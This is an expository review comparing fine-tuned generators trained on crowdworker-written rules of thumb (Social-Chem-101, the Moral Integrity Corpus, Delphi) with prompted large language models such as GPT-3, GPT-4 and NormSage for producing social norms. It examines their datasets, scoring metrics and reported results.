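# Prompted large language models versus fine-tuned generators for producing social norms

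## What a norm generator does and the two ways to build one

A social norm is a shared expectation in some group about how people should behave, or about how they normally do. Hardly anyone writes these expectations down, but most people in a block of flats know that running a blender at five in the morning is rude. Chatbots, content filters and automated advisers constantly handle situations where such expectations apply, and since about 2020 researchers in natural language processing have built systems that put them into words. A norm generator is one of these systems. It takes a description of a situation and produces one or more norms that apply to it.

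Developers have two main ways to build a norm generator. They can take a pretrained language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word, and train it further on norms that people wrote. Or they can prompt a large general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 or one of its successors, to produce norms. Prompting takes much less work, but it is harder to tell whether it produces the same norms as further training.

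### From a situation to a rule

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) set the format that much of the later work uses. Its unit is the rule of thumb (RoT), a one-sentence norm that joins a judgment to an action. In "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", the judgment is "it is rude" and the action is running a blender at 5am. "Boats are expensive" is not an RoT because it does not judge an action.

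One of their examples starts from the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me" and gives four rules. Two concern the person who threw the punch: "It is unacceptable to injure a person", but "It is OK to want to take revenge". The other two concern the friend, who should not have stolen and who betrayed a friend by doing so.

None of the four settles whether the punch was justified, because judging an act is a different task from writing norms. Delphi, a 2021 model whose training data included the rules from *Social Chemistry 101*, does judge acts. Given an act such as killing a bear to save your child, it returns a judgment such as "it is bad". Critics objected that this gives one program's opinion global authority. In *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) side with the critics and offer their rules only as descriptions of the moral assumptions behind a chatbot's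 reply. In one of their examples, a user asks a chatbot whether it ever smokes marijuana illegally, and the chatbot answers that it does, to relax, and that this helps its anxiety. The reply breaks two of the rules attached to it (harmful substances are bad, and so is breaking the law) and fits two others (recreational drugs are okay to try, and people should be able to use any treatment that works).

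The two tasks overlap because every rule of thumb contains a judgment. If a generator outputs only its most probable rule for the punch, that rule is more or less a verdict. The tasks are most distinct when the generator outputs several rules that can conflict.

### Two corpora that people wrote

A norm corpus is a dataset of norms, each paired with the situation it was written for. Comparisons between training and prompting mostly use two large English corpora.

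Social-Chem-101, a dataset Forbes and colleagues released in 2020, contains 292,000 rules of thumb for 104,000 one-line situations. About 32,000 of the situations are titles of posts on the Reddit forum r/confessions, and 30,000 are titles from r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Another 30,000 are sentences from ROCStories, a collection of very short everyday stories, and 12,000 are headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby. The people who wrote the rules saw only the one line, not the full post, story or letter it came from.

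Those people were crowdworkers, who wrote one to five rules per situation and were told to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as they would to a five-year-old. Each rule had to make sense without its situation and be neither too narrow nor too vague. For "Not tipping my cashier last Tuesday", "It's rude to be cheap" was too vague and a rule about last Tuesday was too narrow, but a rule that not tipping cashiers in retail or grocery stores is usually OK was acceptable. Workers also had to avoid paraphrasing or simply inverting their own rules. The rules average ten words. When a model trained on this corpus writes short, general, slightly parental sentences, it is reproducing the style set by these instructions as well as the workers' norms.

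After a paid qualification test and a manual review of their early work, 137 workers took part. Of these, 89% identified as white, 55% were women and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to English-speaking cultures in North America.

Workers also labelled each rule along twelve dimensions, including whether the action is legal, how much cultural pressure people feel about it, and what share of people would probably agree. The agreement label matters because a norm is supposed to be shared, but nobody surveyed a population to measure agreement. For most rules, the evidence that others hold the norm is a crowdworker's guess. The exception is a set of 400 rules, each labelled by 50 workers. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) reports that these rules came in equal parts from the four sources and that 100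 annotators took part in total. In this set, women and people in cities guessed that more people would agree than other workers did.

The Moral Integrity Corpus covers conversations with chatbots. Ziems and colleagues took nearly five million posts from r/AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions, and filtered them for moral and strongly subjective vocabulary, which left 217,700 questions. They put each question to three chatbots of the time (BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo) and used a classifier to remove replies that made no sense or had no moral content. Each prompt-reply pair in a random subset of 38,000 went to three workers, who each wrote one rule for it, producing 99,000 distinct rules in total.

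The 186 workers all lived in the United States and were mostly liberal. The quarter who leaned conservative wrote 22% of the annotations. Ziems and colleagues asked the workers about their politics, which builders of earlier moral datasets generally had not done. They also gave the workers a search bar for looking up example rules in Social-Chem-101. That was sensible for quality, but it made the newer corpus similar in style to the older one, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent collections would be.

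### Fine-tuning and prompting

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on examples of one task, so that its weights, the numbers that determine its output, change. A fine-tuned generator is a model that has had this treatment on a norm corpus. Write $s$ for the situation and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for the words (strictly, word fragments called tokens) of the rule that a worker wrote for it. The model, with weights $\theta$, gives that rule the log-probability

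$$\log p_\theta(r \mid s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid s, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise this sum across the corpus. Given the punch and the words "It is unacceptable to", the model should put more probability on "injure" and less on "applaud". For a new situation, the trained model produces a rule one token at a time from the probabilities it has learned. Forbes and colleagues also give the model some of the labels as input, so that a user can request a rule about fairness, for example.

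The formula gives a rule a high score if these particular workers would probably have written it, regardless of whether the norm is sound or anyone holds it. Training on this objective teaches both the content of norms and the format of a rule of thumb, so if the output later improves, we can't tell which of the two caused it. The training certainly does teach format. Forbes and colleagues excluded the version of GPT-2 XL without fine-tuning from their human evaluation because its output did not look like rules of thumb at all.

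In prompting, the developer writes instructions and the model continues the text, without changing the model's weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, established the terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot" for two kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples, such as a request to list the social norms that bear on punching a friend who stole. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples, here situations with their rules, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. The examples affect the output only while they are in the prompt. *NORMSAGE* (Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues, 2022) describes a zero-shot system for finding norms in conversations, which gives GPT-3 a stretch of dialogue, a question and a header describing the material.

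Brown and colleagues write that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task, and they warn that the resulting model may do badly on material unlike its training set. A few-shot prompt needs a few dozen examples at most, and a zero-shot prompt needs none. However, GPT-3's few-shot results in 2020 were worse than those of the best fine-tuned models on most tasks, though this is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

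The computing needed for fine-tuning used to be a reason to avoid it, but for models of moderate size it mostly no longer is. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) studied how norm data shifts a model's behaviour by fine-tuning three models of 9 to 12 billion parameters. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They needed only part of a single A100 graphics processor, at most 300 training steps and 2,894 training records from Social-Chem-101, by then six years old. The data was a bigger problem than the hardware, because the situations in the corpus averaged 11 words, which was too short for the purpose. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had a commercial model, GPT-5 mini, expand them into scenarios of about 250 words.

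Prompting takes almost no setup, but every norm requires a run of the large model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2 XL. Fine-tuning requires the weights, or a company that will train the model on the customer's behalf, but a developer who holds the weights can keep the generator unchanged for years. A developer who prompts a proprietary model needs only an account, but depends on the provider to keep that model available and usually cannot find out which training text its norms came from.

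### How researchers score a norm

Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from how they measure success. Reference similarity is a score for how closely generated text matches a human-written answer. ROUGE and BLEU count shared words and phrases. The ROUGE-L variant measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so a synonym gets some credit.

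If the reference is "It is unacceptable to injure a person", the sentence "It is unacceptable to trust a person" gets a ROUGE-L of 0.86 because it shares six of its seven words with the reference in the same order. "Don't hit people" gets zero because it shares no words with the reference.

Reference similarity favours a model fine-tuned on norms by the same writers as the reference. It reproduces their stock openings and ten-word length, which raise its score whatever the content. A prompted model that writes a longer sentence or adds an exception scores lower, even when the norm is right.

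A test by Ziems and colleagues shows the size of this effect. They ran a GPT-2 model trained on Social-Chem-101 on the Moral Integrity Corpus, and it got a ROUGE-L of 26.5 out of 100, barely above the 26.2 for rules picked at random from that corpus. But on a five-point scale of relevance, human raters gave the model 3.68 and the random rules 2.37. A GPT-2 model trained on the Moral Integrity Corpus itself, with the same method of sampling words, scored ten points higher on ROUGE-L but was rated about as relevant, at 3.66. House style does not explain the whole ROUGE-L gap, since the Social-Chem model's outputs averaged 33 words and raters found only 64% of them well-formed.

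Similarity to reference norms is more trustworthy for comparing models that share a training set. For the six models that Forbes and colleagues trained on Social-Chem-101, BLEU and human ratings of relevance give the same ranking when the models choose their own labels. Even so, on the Moral Integrity Corpus, the BART model reached a ROUGE-L of about 40, although raters found its rules no more relevant than random ones.

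Human rating avoids the dependence on one wording. Ziems and colleagues had three workers judge each of 200 outputs per model for form, fluency and relevance. Fung and colleagues had ten workers per example score five qualities from 1 to 5 and mark the best norms. Such ratings cost money, and scores can't be compared across papers because the scales differ too much (relevance runs from 1 to 3 in *Social Chemistry 101*). Raters' tastes can also affect the scores. In the Moral Integrity Corpus study, some generated rules scored higher on fluency than the human-written ones, and Ziems and colleagues suspect that their blander, more neutral style appealed to more people.

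Recent papers often replace the human rater with another language model. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this when comparing a trained generator with the same base model given three examples in its prompt. On Moral Stories, a set of short narratives with norms attached, the trained version scored higher on ROUGE-L (0.128 against 0.114) but lower on the judge model's rating of how well the norm matched in meaning (0.831 against 0.852).

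### Three positions

Researchers who train on norm corpora hold that a model can write usable norms for new situations after learning from many human-written ones. Those who use prompting, including Fung and colleagues, hold that a large pretrained model already stores this knowledge implicitly and that the right prompt is enough to draw it out. A third group favours distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, and holds that a large model can write most of the training examples that crowdworkers used to write. Zhang and colleagues, for example, recently used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to turn 610 existing norm statements into 1,290 training examples, then trained a 9-billion-parameter generator on them.

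All three address whether the growth of language models has removed the need for curated norm data or has changed what the rules look like.

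## The case for training on norms that people wrote

The argument for norm corpora starts from an objection to web text, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), who built Delphi, the model that judges acts, set out most fully in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They argue that a language model absorbs moral attitudes from web text only indirectly, along with the writers' prejudices, which it cannot recognise. In their view, regulation and human supervision can't make up for this, so someone has to teach the model explicitly. They propose to do so with a "moral textbook", a large set of ordinary people's judgments on everyday acts.

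Ziems and colleagues arrived at the same remedy while addressing harmful chatbots. By 2022 developers could block particular words, or reward good replies and punish bad ones. Blocking words doesn't stop a reply that is bad only as an answer to a particular question. Rewarding good replies requires somebody to judge first which replies are good, and Ziems and colleagues saw a shortage of such judgments to train on.

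Jiang and colleagues prefer examples to written principles and take their method from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed showing many people a variety of situations, collecting their judgments and looking for shared patterns. Jiang and colleagues argue that because people disagree about which general principles are right, researchers who pick the principles impose their own values. They also argue that AI can't apply an abstract principle to a real case. When someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, for example, the norm against lying conflicts with the norm against hurting people you love.

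The point about abstract principles is weaker now than when it was first made. The earlier paper said that AI in its current form could not follow high-level directives. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) write only that applying abstract rules in complex situations is challenging for AI. The point about imposed values doesn't depend on how capable models are, so scale doesn't affect it.

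### What the generators learn to predict

Forbes and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained architectures (GPT, GPT-2, BART and T5) on Social-Chem-101 and called them Neural Norm Transformers. Each training record contains a situation $s$, a rule $r$ and the workers' labels $b$. They turned every label value into a special token, joined the fields into one string and trained the model to predict it token by token.

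They also make several copies of each record with different fields missing. In one copy, the model produces the rule from the situation alone, $p(r \mid s)$. In another, it also gets the labels, $p(r \mid s, b)$, and in another it produces both the labels and a rule that fits them, $p(r, b \mid s)$. The same model can therefore handle both open and specific requests.

For the Moral Integrity Corpus, Ziems and colleagues replace the situation with a user's question and a chatbot's reply, and again train the model to give the worker's rule a high log-probability, averaged over its tokens. BART and T5 process the conversation with an encoder and are trained to predict only the rule. GPT-2 treats the question, reply and rule as one continuous text, so it is also trained to predict the question and reply. Ziems and colleagues trained each model for up to five passes over the data and kept the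 version with the best BLEU score on held-out conversations. They therefore selected models for similarity to the workers' wording before any rater saw the output.

### How the rules compare with human ones

Forbes and colleagues tested their models on situations held out of training, and raters scored each rule's relevance from 1 to 3. When the models chose their own labels, T5 scored highest at 2.78, ahead of BART (2.60) and GPT-2 XL (2.53). Raters never scored a rule that a worker had written for the same situation, so the results don't measure how close the models came to people. The human-written rules in the comparison all came from elsewhere in the corpus. Rules picked at random scored 1.25, and rules copied from the most similar training situation scored 2.00.

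Forbes and colleagues also trained a copy of GPT-2 XL on the corpus from random weights instead of pretrained ones. Its rules scored 1.37 for relevance, hardly better than random rules. It did much better on BLEU, scoring 4.39, compared with 6.53 for the copy that was both pretrained and fine-tuned and 0.46 for a copy that was only pretrained. So the corpus alone taught the model to write sentences that look like rules of thumb, but the ability to fit a rule to a situation depended heavily on pretraining. This counts against the view that the corpus is the source of the moral knowledge. It isn't decisive, because a model without pretraining also lacks a general grasp of English, and the test can't separate that from a lack of knowledge about norms.

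The models often failed to produce the particular kind of rule requested. Forbes and colleagues measured how well raters' labels for the output matched the labels in the request, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the level of public agreement, GPT-2 XL scored 0.38 and T5 0.40, while random rules scored 0.41. None of the models could write, on request, a norm that most people hold or one that few people hold. This is a weakness in a system for stating shared expectations, although the agreement labels were themselves only workers' guesses.

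Ziems and colleagues did have raters score the workers' own rules. They also varied the decoding method, the procedure for turning a model's probabilities into a sentence. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial sentences at once, here three, so it can find a sentence that is more probable overall despite a less probable start. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, here 0.9.

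| Source of the rule | ROUGE-L | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| T5, greedy | 36.1 | 3.57 |
| T5, beam search | 52.6 | 4.02 |
| GPT-2, greedy | 33.2 | 3.64 |
| GPT-2, beam search | 51.6 | 4.03 |
| BART, greedy | 39.9 | 2.35 |
| BART, beam search | 39.4 | 2.44 |
| Copied from the most similar training conversation | 33.1 | 3.65 |
| Written by a worker for this conversation | – | 4.03 |

With beam search, GPT-2 and T5 matched the workers on relevance and came close on fluency, scoring 4.57 and 4.51 against the workers' 4.55. (Ziems and colleagues credit these two models with a fluency of 4.67, but in their results that score belongs to BART, whose rules were fluent but mostly irrelevant.) The decoding method mattered much more than the choice between GPT-2 and T5, which hardly mattered. With greedy decoding, neither model did better than copying a worker's rule from the nearest training conversation.

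Ziems and colleagues round the best ROUGE-L to 53, but this score counts only the closest of three reference rules for each conversation. For beam search and nucleus sampling, they also generated three candidates and kept "the highest scoring hypothesis". This is normal practice if the score is the candidate's probability under the model. If it is closeness to the references, both the ROUGE-L and the relevance ratings overstate how well the models would do in actual use, where there are no references to choose by. Beam search also shortened GPT-2's rules from ten words to about eight. A short, general rule applies to more conversations, which may explain some of the gain in relevance.

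Ziems and colleagues don't consider the task solved. They report that nearly 28% of the rules from even the best T5 are irrelevant, meaning they score below 2 for relevance. This is hard to reconcile with T5's average of 4.02, since the remaining 72% of its rules would have to average at least 4.8 out of 5. Either the failure rate is lower or it comes from a different count.

They are more convincing on why conversations are hard. A reply can take two positions at once, as when a chatbot supports the troops and opposes the war in Iraq. It can also be wicked for no reason, as when a chatbot that was asked whether all life has equal value said it would enjoy seeing the user's dog die in a fight with its own. Some replies seem innocent until you read the question. Asked about its latest romantic interest, one chatbot answered, "I discovered how much I love my sister." If the question is which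 family member you would kill if you had to, any complete answer breaks a rule.

### Delphi against GPT-3

Neither study compared its generators with a large prompted model. The Delphi study makes that comparison, but it has a serious limitation because it tests verdicts and not norm writing. Delphi classifies an act as good, bad or discretionary and gives a short judgment such as "it's rude". It also agrees or disagrees with statements such as "women cannot be scientists". A high score on these tasks doesn't show that a model could state the norms behind its verdicts.

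Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank (unrelated to the NormBank dataset), a set of 1.7 million judgments that they converted from existing datasets. About 87% of the judgments come from Social-Chem-101. To make the agree-or-disagree items, they automatically reversed the judgments in rules of thumb. For example, "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" also appears with "rude" in place of "kind", and the right answer is then to disagree. Delphi has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as the GPT-3 model they compared it with.

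Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-3 no examples, 3 examples or 30. With examples, GPT-3 continued the pattern in the prompt. With no examples, they attached a description of each possible label to the act and took the combination GPT-3 assigned the highest probability. They didn't ask the model questions the way a chatbot user would.

| Model | Verdicts on acts (%) | Verdicts on statements (%) | Reported overall score |
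|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 93.5 | 98.0 | 92.8 |
| GPT-3, 30 examples | 68.9 | 82.2 | 82.8 |
| GPT-3, 3 examples | 67.8 | 74.5 | 75.2 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 52.3 | 68.1 | 60.2 |
| Always the commonest label | 66.1 | 50.0 | – |

These results are for held-out validation items, and for acts they merge "good" with "discretionary". The overall scores mix two measures. For Delphi and for GPT-3 with examples, the score equals the average share of written judgments that human raters accepted. For GPT-3 without examples, it equals the average of the two verdict columns. The often-quoted comparison of Delphi's 92.8 with 60.2 for GPT-3 without examples therefore uses a different measure for each model, but it doesn't exaggerate Delphi's lead, because Delphi's verdict columns average 95.8.

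Jiang and colleagues conclude that even the most powerful pretrained models learn minimal knowledge of human morality by default, and that teaching them more requires high-quality human judgments. On this evidence, the conclusion was reasonable for GPT-3. With no examples, its verdicts on acts were worse than always giving the most common label, and with 30 examples they were barely better.

But Delphi had a large advantage because it had trained on 1.4 million items from the same datasets as the test, produced by the same workers in the same format. GPT-3 was given 30 examples at most, because its prompt had room for only 2,049 tokens, and its overall score was still rising when the prompt was full.

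To test the models outside the Norm Bank, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 new items by adding context to simple acts. Delphi got 88.7% right, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3 with 3 examples and 72.6% with 30. Both models rated mowing the lawn at night negatively, but only Delphi's rating changed when the person lived in the middle of nowhere. GPT-3 also rated exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as good. The set is small and Delphi's builders wrote it, but it is better evidence of general ability than the main test.

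Delphi was also fairly accurate with much less training data. In the journal version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues report 86.9% accuracy after training on 0.1% of the examples, roughly 1,400 judgments, compared with 93.2% after training on the full set.

### The reply from GPT-4

Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) soon provided a counterexample to the conclusion about pretrained models. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* tested GPT-4 on a public benchmark of moral judgments by crowdworkers. The benchmark's justice questions come in groups of four similar statements, some reasonable and some not. One group gives reasons why the speaker deserves community service from a judge instead of jail, including a reasonable one ("because I only stole a candy bar") and an unreasonable one ("because I'm white"). A model gets credit for a group only if it judges all four statements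 correctly, so guessing yields 6.25%.

With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 70% of the justice groups right. Rodionov and colleagues quote 43.3% for Delphi. A group counts as right only if every statement in it is judged correctly, which widens the gap. If errors are independent, those figures correspond to about 91% and 81% of single statements. GPT-4's headline score of 86% on justice came from prompts that included the 50 human-labelled examples most similar to each question. With 50 examples picked at random, it scored 77%. Human judgments therefore still improved the model's verdicts, but through the prompt rather than through training.

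GPT-4 also outscored Delphi on questions of duty (76% to 31%) and commonsense morality (86% to 69%). Its lead on virtues (88% to 18.2%) means little because Rodionov and colleagues gave GPT-4 an easier version of the task.

The study is small, with 50 to 100 items per category. Sampling error on the zero-shot justice score is about plus or minus nine points, so the lead over Delphi is reliable, but its exact size is uncertain. The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. On short stories, GPT-4 scored 95% when asked whether the conduct was ethically acceptable and 78% when asked whether the author did the right thing. The 86% for commonsense morality combines the best wording for short stories with the best for long ones.

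GPT-4 may also have trained on the benchmark, which was public before its release. Rodionov and colleagues call its results impressive on the assumption that it had not, and they point to its explanations as a sign that it did more than memorise. One answer counted as an error was that it is unreasonable to demand a new hotel room over a single bug, which is at least arguable, depending on the bug. They conclude that researchers can stop debating whether AI can learn to predict human moral judgments.

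Newer models have narrowed Delphi's lead on its own data, but Delphi is still ahead. Jiang and colleagues added these models in the journal version of their paper. Without examples, GPT-3.5 matched the workers' judgments 79.4% of the time and GPT-4 79.5%, compared with 92.8% for Delphi. The researchers take this as evidence that scale and general alignment training don't fully equip a model to predict human moral judgment.

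Differences between the datasets may help explain the two results. ETHICS deliberately uses commonsense scenarios that wouldn't divide opinion. The Norm Bank contains many acts that are a matter of taste, and a model has to guess whether a particular worker called them good, bad or discretionary. Delphi learned the workers' labelling habits from more than a million examples, while GPT-4 had none. GPT-4's score of 79.5% may therefore reflect unfamiliar labelling as much as missing moral knowledge. Giving it a few hundred Norm Bank examples in its prompt would help to separate these explanations.

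### What survives

The verdict results now support a narrower claim than the original one, that training on a group's judgments helps a model predict that group's judgments. Jiang and colleagues have partly adopted this narrower view. In 2021 they wrote of teaching machines a moral sense, and in 2025 they describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants. The other advantages of human-written norm data have little to do with which model gives better verdicts.

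One advantage of training on norms that people wrote is that the generated rules have a consistent form. Forbes and colleagues ran their GPT-2 XL generator on 50,000 political headlines and compared the labels on its rules with the political leanings of the news sources. The generator produced more rules about fairness and care for headlines from the left, and more about loyalty and sanctity for headlines from the right, in line with earlier work in moral psychology. The correlations are tiny (0.05 at most for these four) and would be hard to detect if the rules varied in length and format between headlines. But a developer can also ask a prompted model for a fixed format, so this advantage has shrunk as models have become better at following instructions.

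The argument that these norms have known authors has held up better. When a fine-tuned generator produces an odd rule, a researcher can search the corpus for similar ones, see which situations prompted them and check what kind of people wrote them. For the Moral Integrity Corpus, that includes the workers' politics. This tracing is imperfect because the generator also draws on its pretraining, and GPT-2 XL's failure without pretraining suggests that this influence is large. But it is more than a user of a proprietary model can do. The known writers may still be unrepresentative, and Jiang and colleagues describe theirs as primarily educated, white and American.

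Outsiders can also inspect and rerun these models, though not always freely. Ziems and colleagues require users of their corpus to complete a data use agreement. On Delphi's code page, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues ask people to fill in a form to get the Norm Bank and to email them for the trained model. A generator built from T5 and Social-Chem-101 is easier to reproduce, since both are public.

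## The case for prompting a large model

Fung and colleagues accept that models trained on norm corpora can write rules for new situations. But they argue that such models struggle to uncover new norms or use much context, and that the corpora draw heavily on Reddit and American life. They propose prompting a large language model instead of relying on collected rules. In their view, a model trained on text from across the internet already stores implicit knowledge of norms, so the developer only has to ask a question that makes the model apply this knowledge to the material at hand.

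If advocates of prompting are right, developers no longer need a dataset that covers every setting. Forbes and colleagues drew Social-Chem-101 from confessions, quarrels, short stories and an advice column, so a generator trained on it has seen norms only for situations from those sources. A developer can prompt a large model with any text, including a haggle with a street vendor, without anyone first writing rules for that setting.

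Fung and colleagues chose conversations because people constantly follow and break norms in them without saying so. Their opening example is a Taiwanese-American parent and son talking about not wasting food. They call deriving norms from conversations "norm discovery." NormSage, their system for doing this, first appeared in 2022, and they published the final version at a computational linguistics conference in December 2023.

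### From a transcript to a norm

Fung and colleagues gathered 1.5 million tokens of dialogue in 140,000 turns. About four-fifths of the tokens come from Chinese text messages, phone calls and online videos. Most of the rest come from ten English-language series and films, including *Friends*, *Grey's Anatomy* and *Citizen Khan*, a comedy about a Pakistani family in Britain. They used series and films because real conversations are private and rarely contain interesting moments. They describe this scripted dialogue as naturally occurring, which overstates how natural it is. Comedies also depend on people breaking norms, so norms are probably easier to find in them than in an ordinary phone call.

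NormSage cuts each transcript into chunks of five lines and handles each one separately. Five lines often leave out who the speakers are and what they want, so the developer can add background, such as the Wikipedia summary of the show. For the film *Outsourced*, the summary explains that Todd Anderson, who works for a company in Seattle, has to go to India to train his replacement, Puro. The developer first prompts GPT-3 with this summary to list each person's country- or state-level culture, skipping anyone whose culture the text doesn't reveal. GPT-3 returns "Todd Anderson: American" and "Puro: Indian" on separate lines, which a program can copy into the main prompt.

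The main prompt opens with a header describing the kind of material, followed by the dialogue and a question that sets out the task. The developer can also add a frame, which is a template for norms, or the cultural labels from the preliminary prompt. The prompt contains no example norms. GPT-3 then writes candidate norms, always in English.

Two filters come next, in which GPT-3 itself judges whether each candidate is correct and whether it bears on the conversation. The last step removes near-duplicates. BERT, a much smaller language model, converts each norm into a list of numbers, and NormSage compares the lists $u$ and $v$ for two norms by their cosine similarity:

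$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. NormSage drops a new norm if its similarity to any stored norm exceeds 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. This threshold is so high that the step mostly removes near-repeats and can leave looser paraphrases in. The score also doesn't measure whether two norms agree, so a norm with nearly the same wording as another but the opposite judgment could be dropped as a duplicate. The remaining norms go into NormsKB, a collection of more than 20,000.

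### A scene from *Fresh off the Boat*

One of the printed examples comes from *Fresh off the Boat*, a comedy about a Taiwanese family in America. Eddie hates his new home and wants to go back to Washington. His mother, Jessica, says they can't and that she isn't enjoying herself either. She has to pretend not to notice that a neighbour, Samantha, is carrying a bag of dog mess that everyone can see. She tells Eddie that she is trying and that he has to try too.

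GPT-3 derived from this exchange the norm that it is "considered polite to try to make the best of a situation", even one you dislike. The norm leaves out Eddie, Washington and the dog, so it can apply to other people. The instructions for Social-Chem-101 asked crowdworkers for this level of generality, and GPT-3 reached it without any such rules to learn from.

The example is less impressive on a second reading, because Jessica says in the scene that they have to make the best of it. GPT-3 mostly restated her line and added that doing so is polite, which fits her treatment of Samantha better than her advice to Eddie. The scene also relies on the unspoken norm that you don't mention a neighbour's embarrassing habits to her face, which the printed norm doesn't capture.

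An exchange from *Citizen Khan* is closer to real discovery. Mr Khan, disputing a booking with Dave, the property manager, announces that he is a community leader, cuts Dave off and demands to see the proper manager. The model's norm is that it is important to listen to others and give them a chance to speak. Nobody in the exchange mentions listening, so the model had to infer the norm from Mr Khan's breach of it. But a Social-Chem worker could have written this norm as easily as the one about making the best of things, so neither example shows that prompting produces norms a corpus would miss.

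It is also hard to tell how much of a norm comes from the dialogue and how much from GPT-3. Fung and colleagues write that each norm applies to the period of its source conversation, but they also theorise that the knowledge is in the model, whose training text comes from other periods as well. A few lines of dialogue can't establish what is usual in a society, so when NormSage generates the norm that a light lunch is common in American culture, GPT-3 must have supplied much of the generalisation.

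### The comparison with trained generators

Fung and colleagues compared NormSage with six baselines on 100 English dialogue samples. Two were generators, a GPT-2 XL model trained on Social-Chem-101 and another model trained on the Moral Integrity Corpus. Two others used BERT to find the rule in these corpora closest to the dialogue and returned it unchanged. The last two were GPT-3 with a plain prompt and T0pp, which is one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3 and was trained on many tasks phrased as prompts.

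Raters from Amazon's Mechanical Turk scored each norm from 1 to 5 on five qualities without knowing which method had produced it. The table leaves out correctness.

| Method | Relevance | Well-formedness | Insightfulness | Relatableness | Judged best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormSage with frame or cultural labels | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 70.4 |
| NormSage without them | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 51.3 |
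| GPT-3, plain prompt | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 25.5 |
| T0pp, prompted | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Social-Chem-101, retrieval | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Social-Chem-101, trained generator | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Moral Integrity Corpus, retrieval | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Moral Integrity Corpus, trained generator | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

The full system did best on every quality. Raters could mark more than one norm as best for a dialogue, so the last column adds up to well over 100%. Even so, they never marked a norm from either trained generator as best.

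The systems differ much less in their ratings than in how often raters judged their norms best (last column). The full system scored 0.4 to 0.8 points higher than retrieval from Social-Chem-101 on every quality, including correctness, but its share of best norms was eleven times as high. Without a frame or labels, NormSage scored below Social-Chem retrieval for form, insight and relatableness, yet raters judged it best in 51.3% of cases and the retrieved rules best in 6.2%. GPT-3 with a plain prompt scored lower than the trained GPT-2 XL on all five qualities, but raters judged it best in 25.5% of cases and never chose GPT-2 XL.

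Uneven output could explain this, since a method that produces an excellent norm for one dialogue and nonsense for the next can have a low average score and still often come first. A retrieved rule is usually acceptable but rarely the best available. The average score matters more than how often a method comes first if an application shows every norm to a user.

Plain GPT-3's low average also fits its poor verdicts in the Delphi study. The full NormSage system had an easier task than GPT-3 had in that study, because it could choose which norms to state and discard doubtful candidates, while GPT-3 had to judge the acts it was given, including the hard cases.

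The rating guidelines may have helped GPT-3 a little. To explain insightfulness, Fung and colleagues showed raters a 25-word sentence about how assigning tasks by expertise "fosters a sense of ownership, motivation, and collaboration". Their example of a norm without insight, "It is nice to deliver good results", reads like a short rule from Social-Chem-101. Their example of a correct norm, that assigning tasks by expertise leads to better project outcomes, is a prediction with no judgment in it. Raters who followed these examples would tend to favour explanatory sentences over plain rules of thumb. Agreement between raters was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 in an earlier version of the paper (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

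### Why copying a rule beat writing one

For both corpora, retrieving an existing rule unchanged worked better than having a trained model write a new one. On Social-Chem, retrieval scored 3.8 for relevance and the generator scored 3.1. On the Moral Integrity Corpus, retrieval scored 3.3 and the generator scored 2.2.

Fung and colleagues attribute the Social-Chem generator's poor performance to the difference between its training data and the test. The generator had learned to continue a single line such as "Punching a friend who stole from me". In this test it received several lines of speech with no summary of the situation, which it had to infer first. Unfamiliar input affects retrieval less because, although the BERT match may be poor, the result is always a complete sentence that a person wrote and that makes sense by itself.

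Earlier results support this explanation. In tests by Forbes and colleagues and by Ziems and colleagues, the best generators beat retrieval on the kind of material they had been trained on. Retrieval did better only when the test moved to television dialogue.

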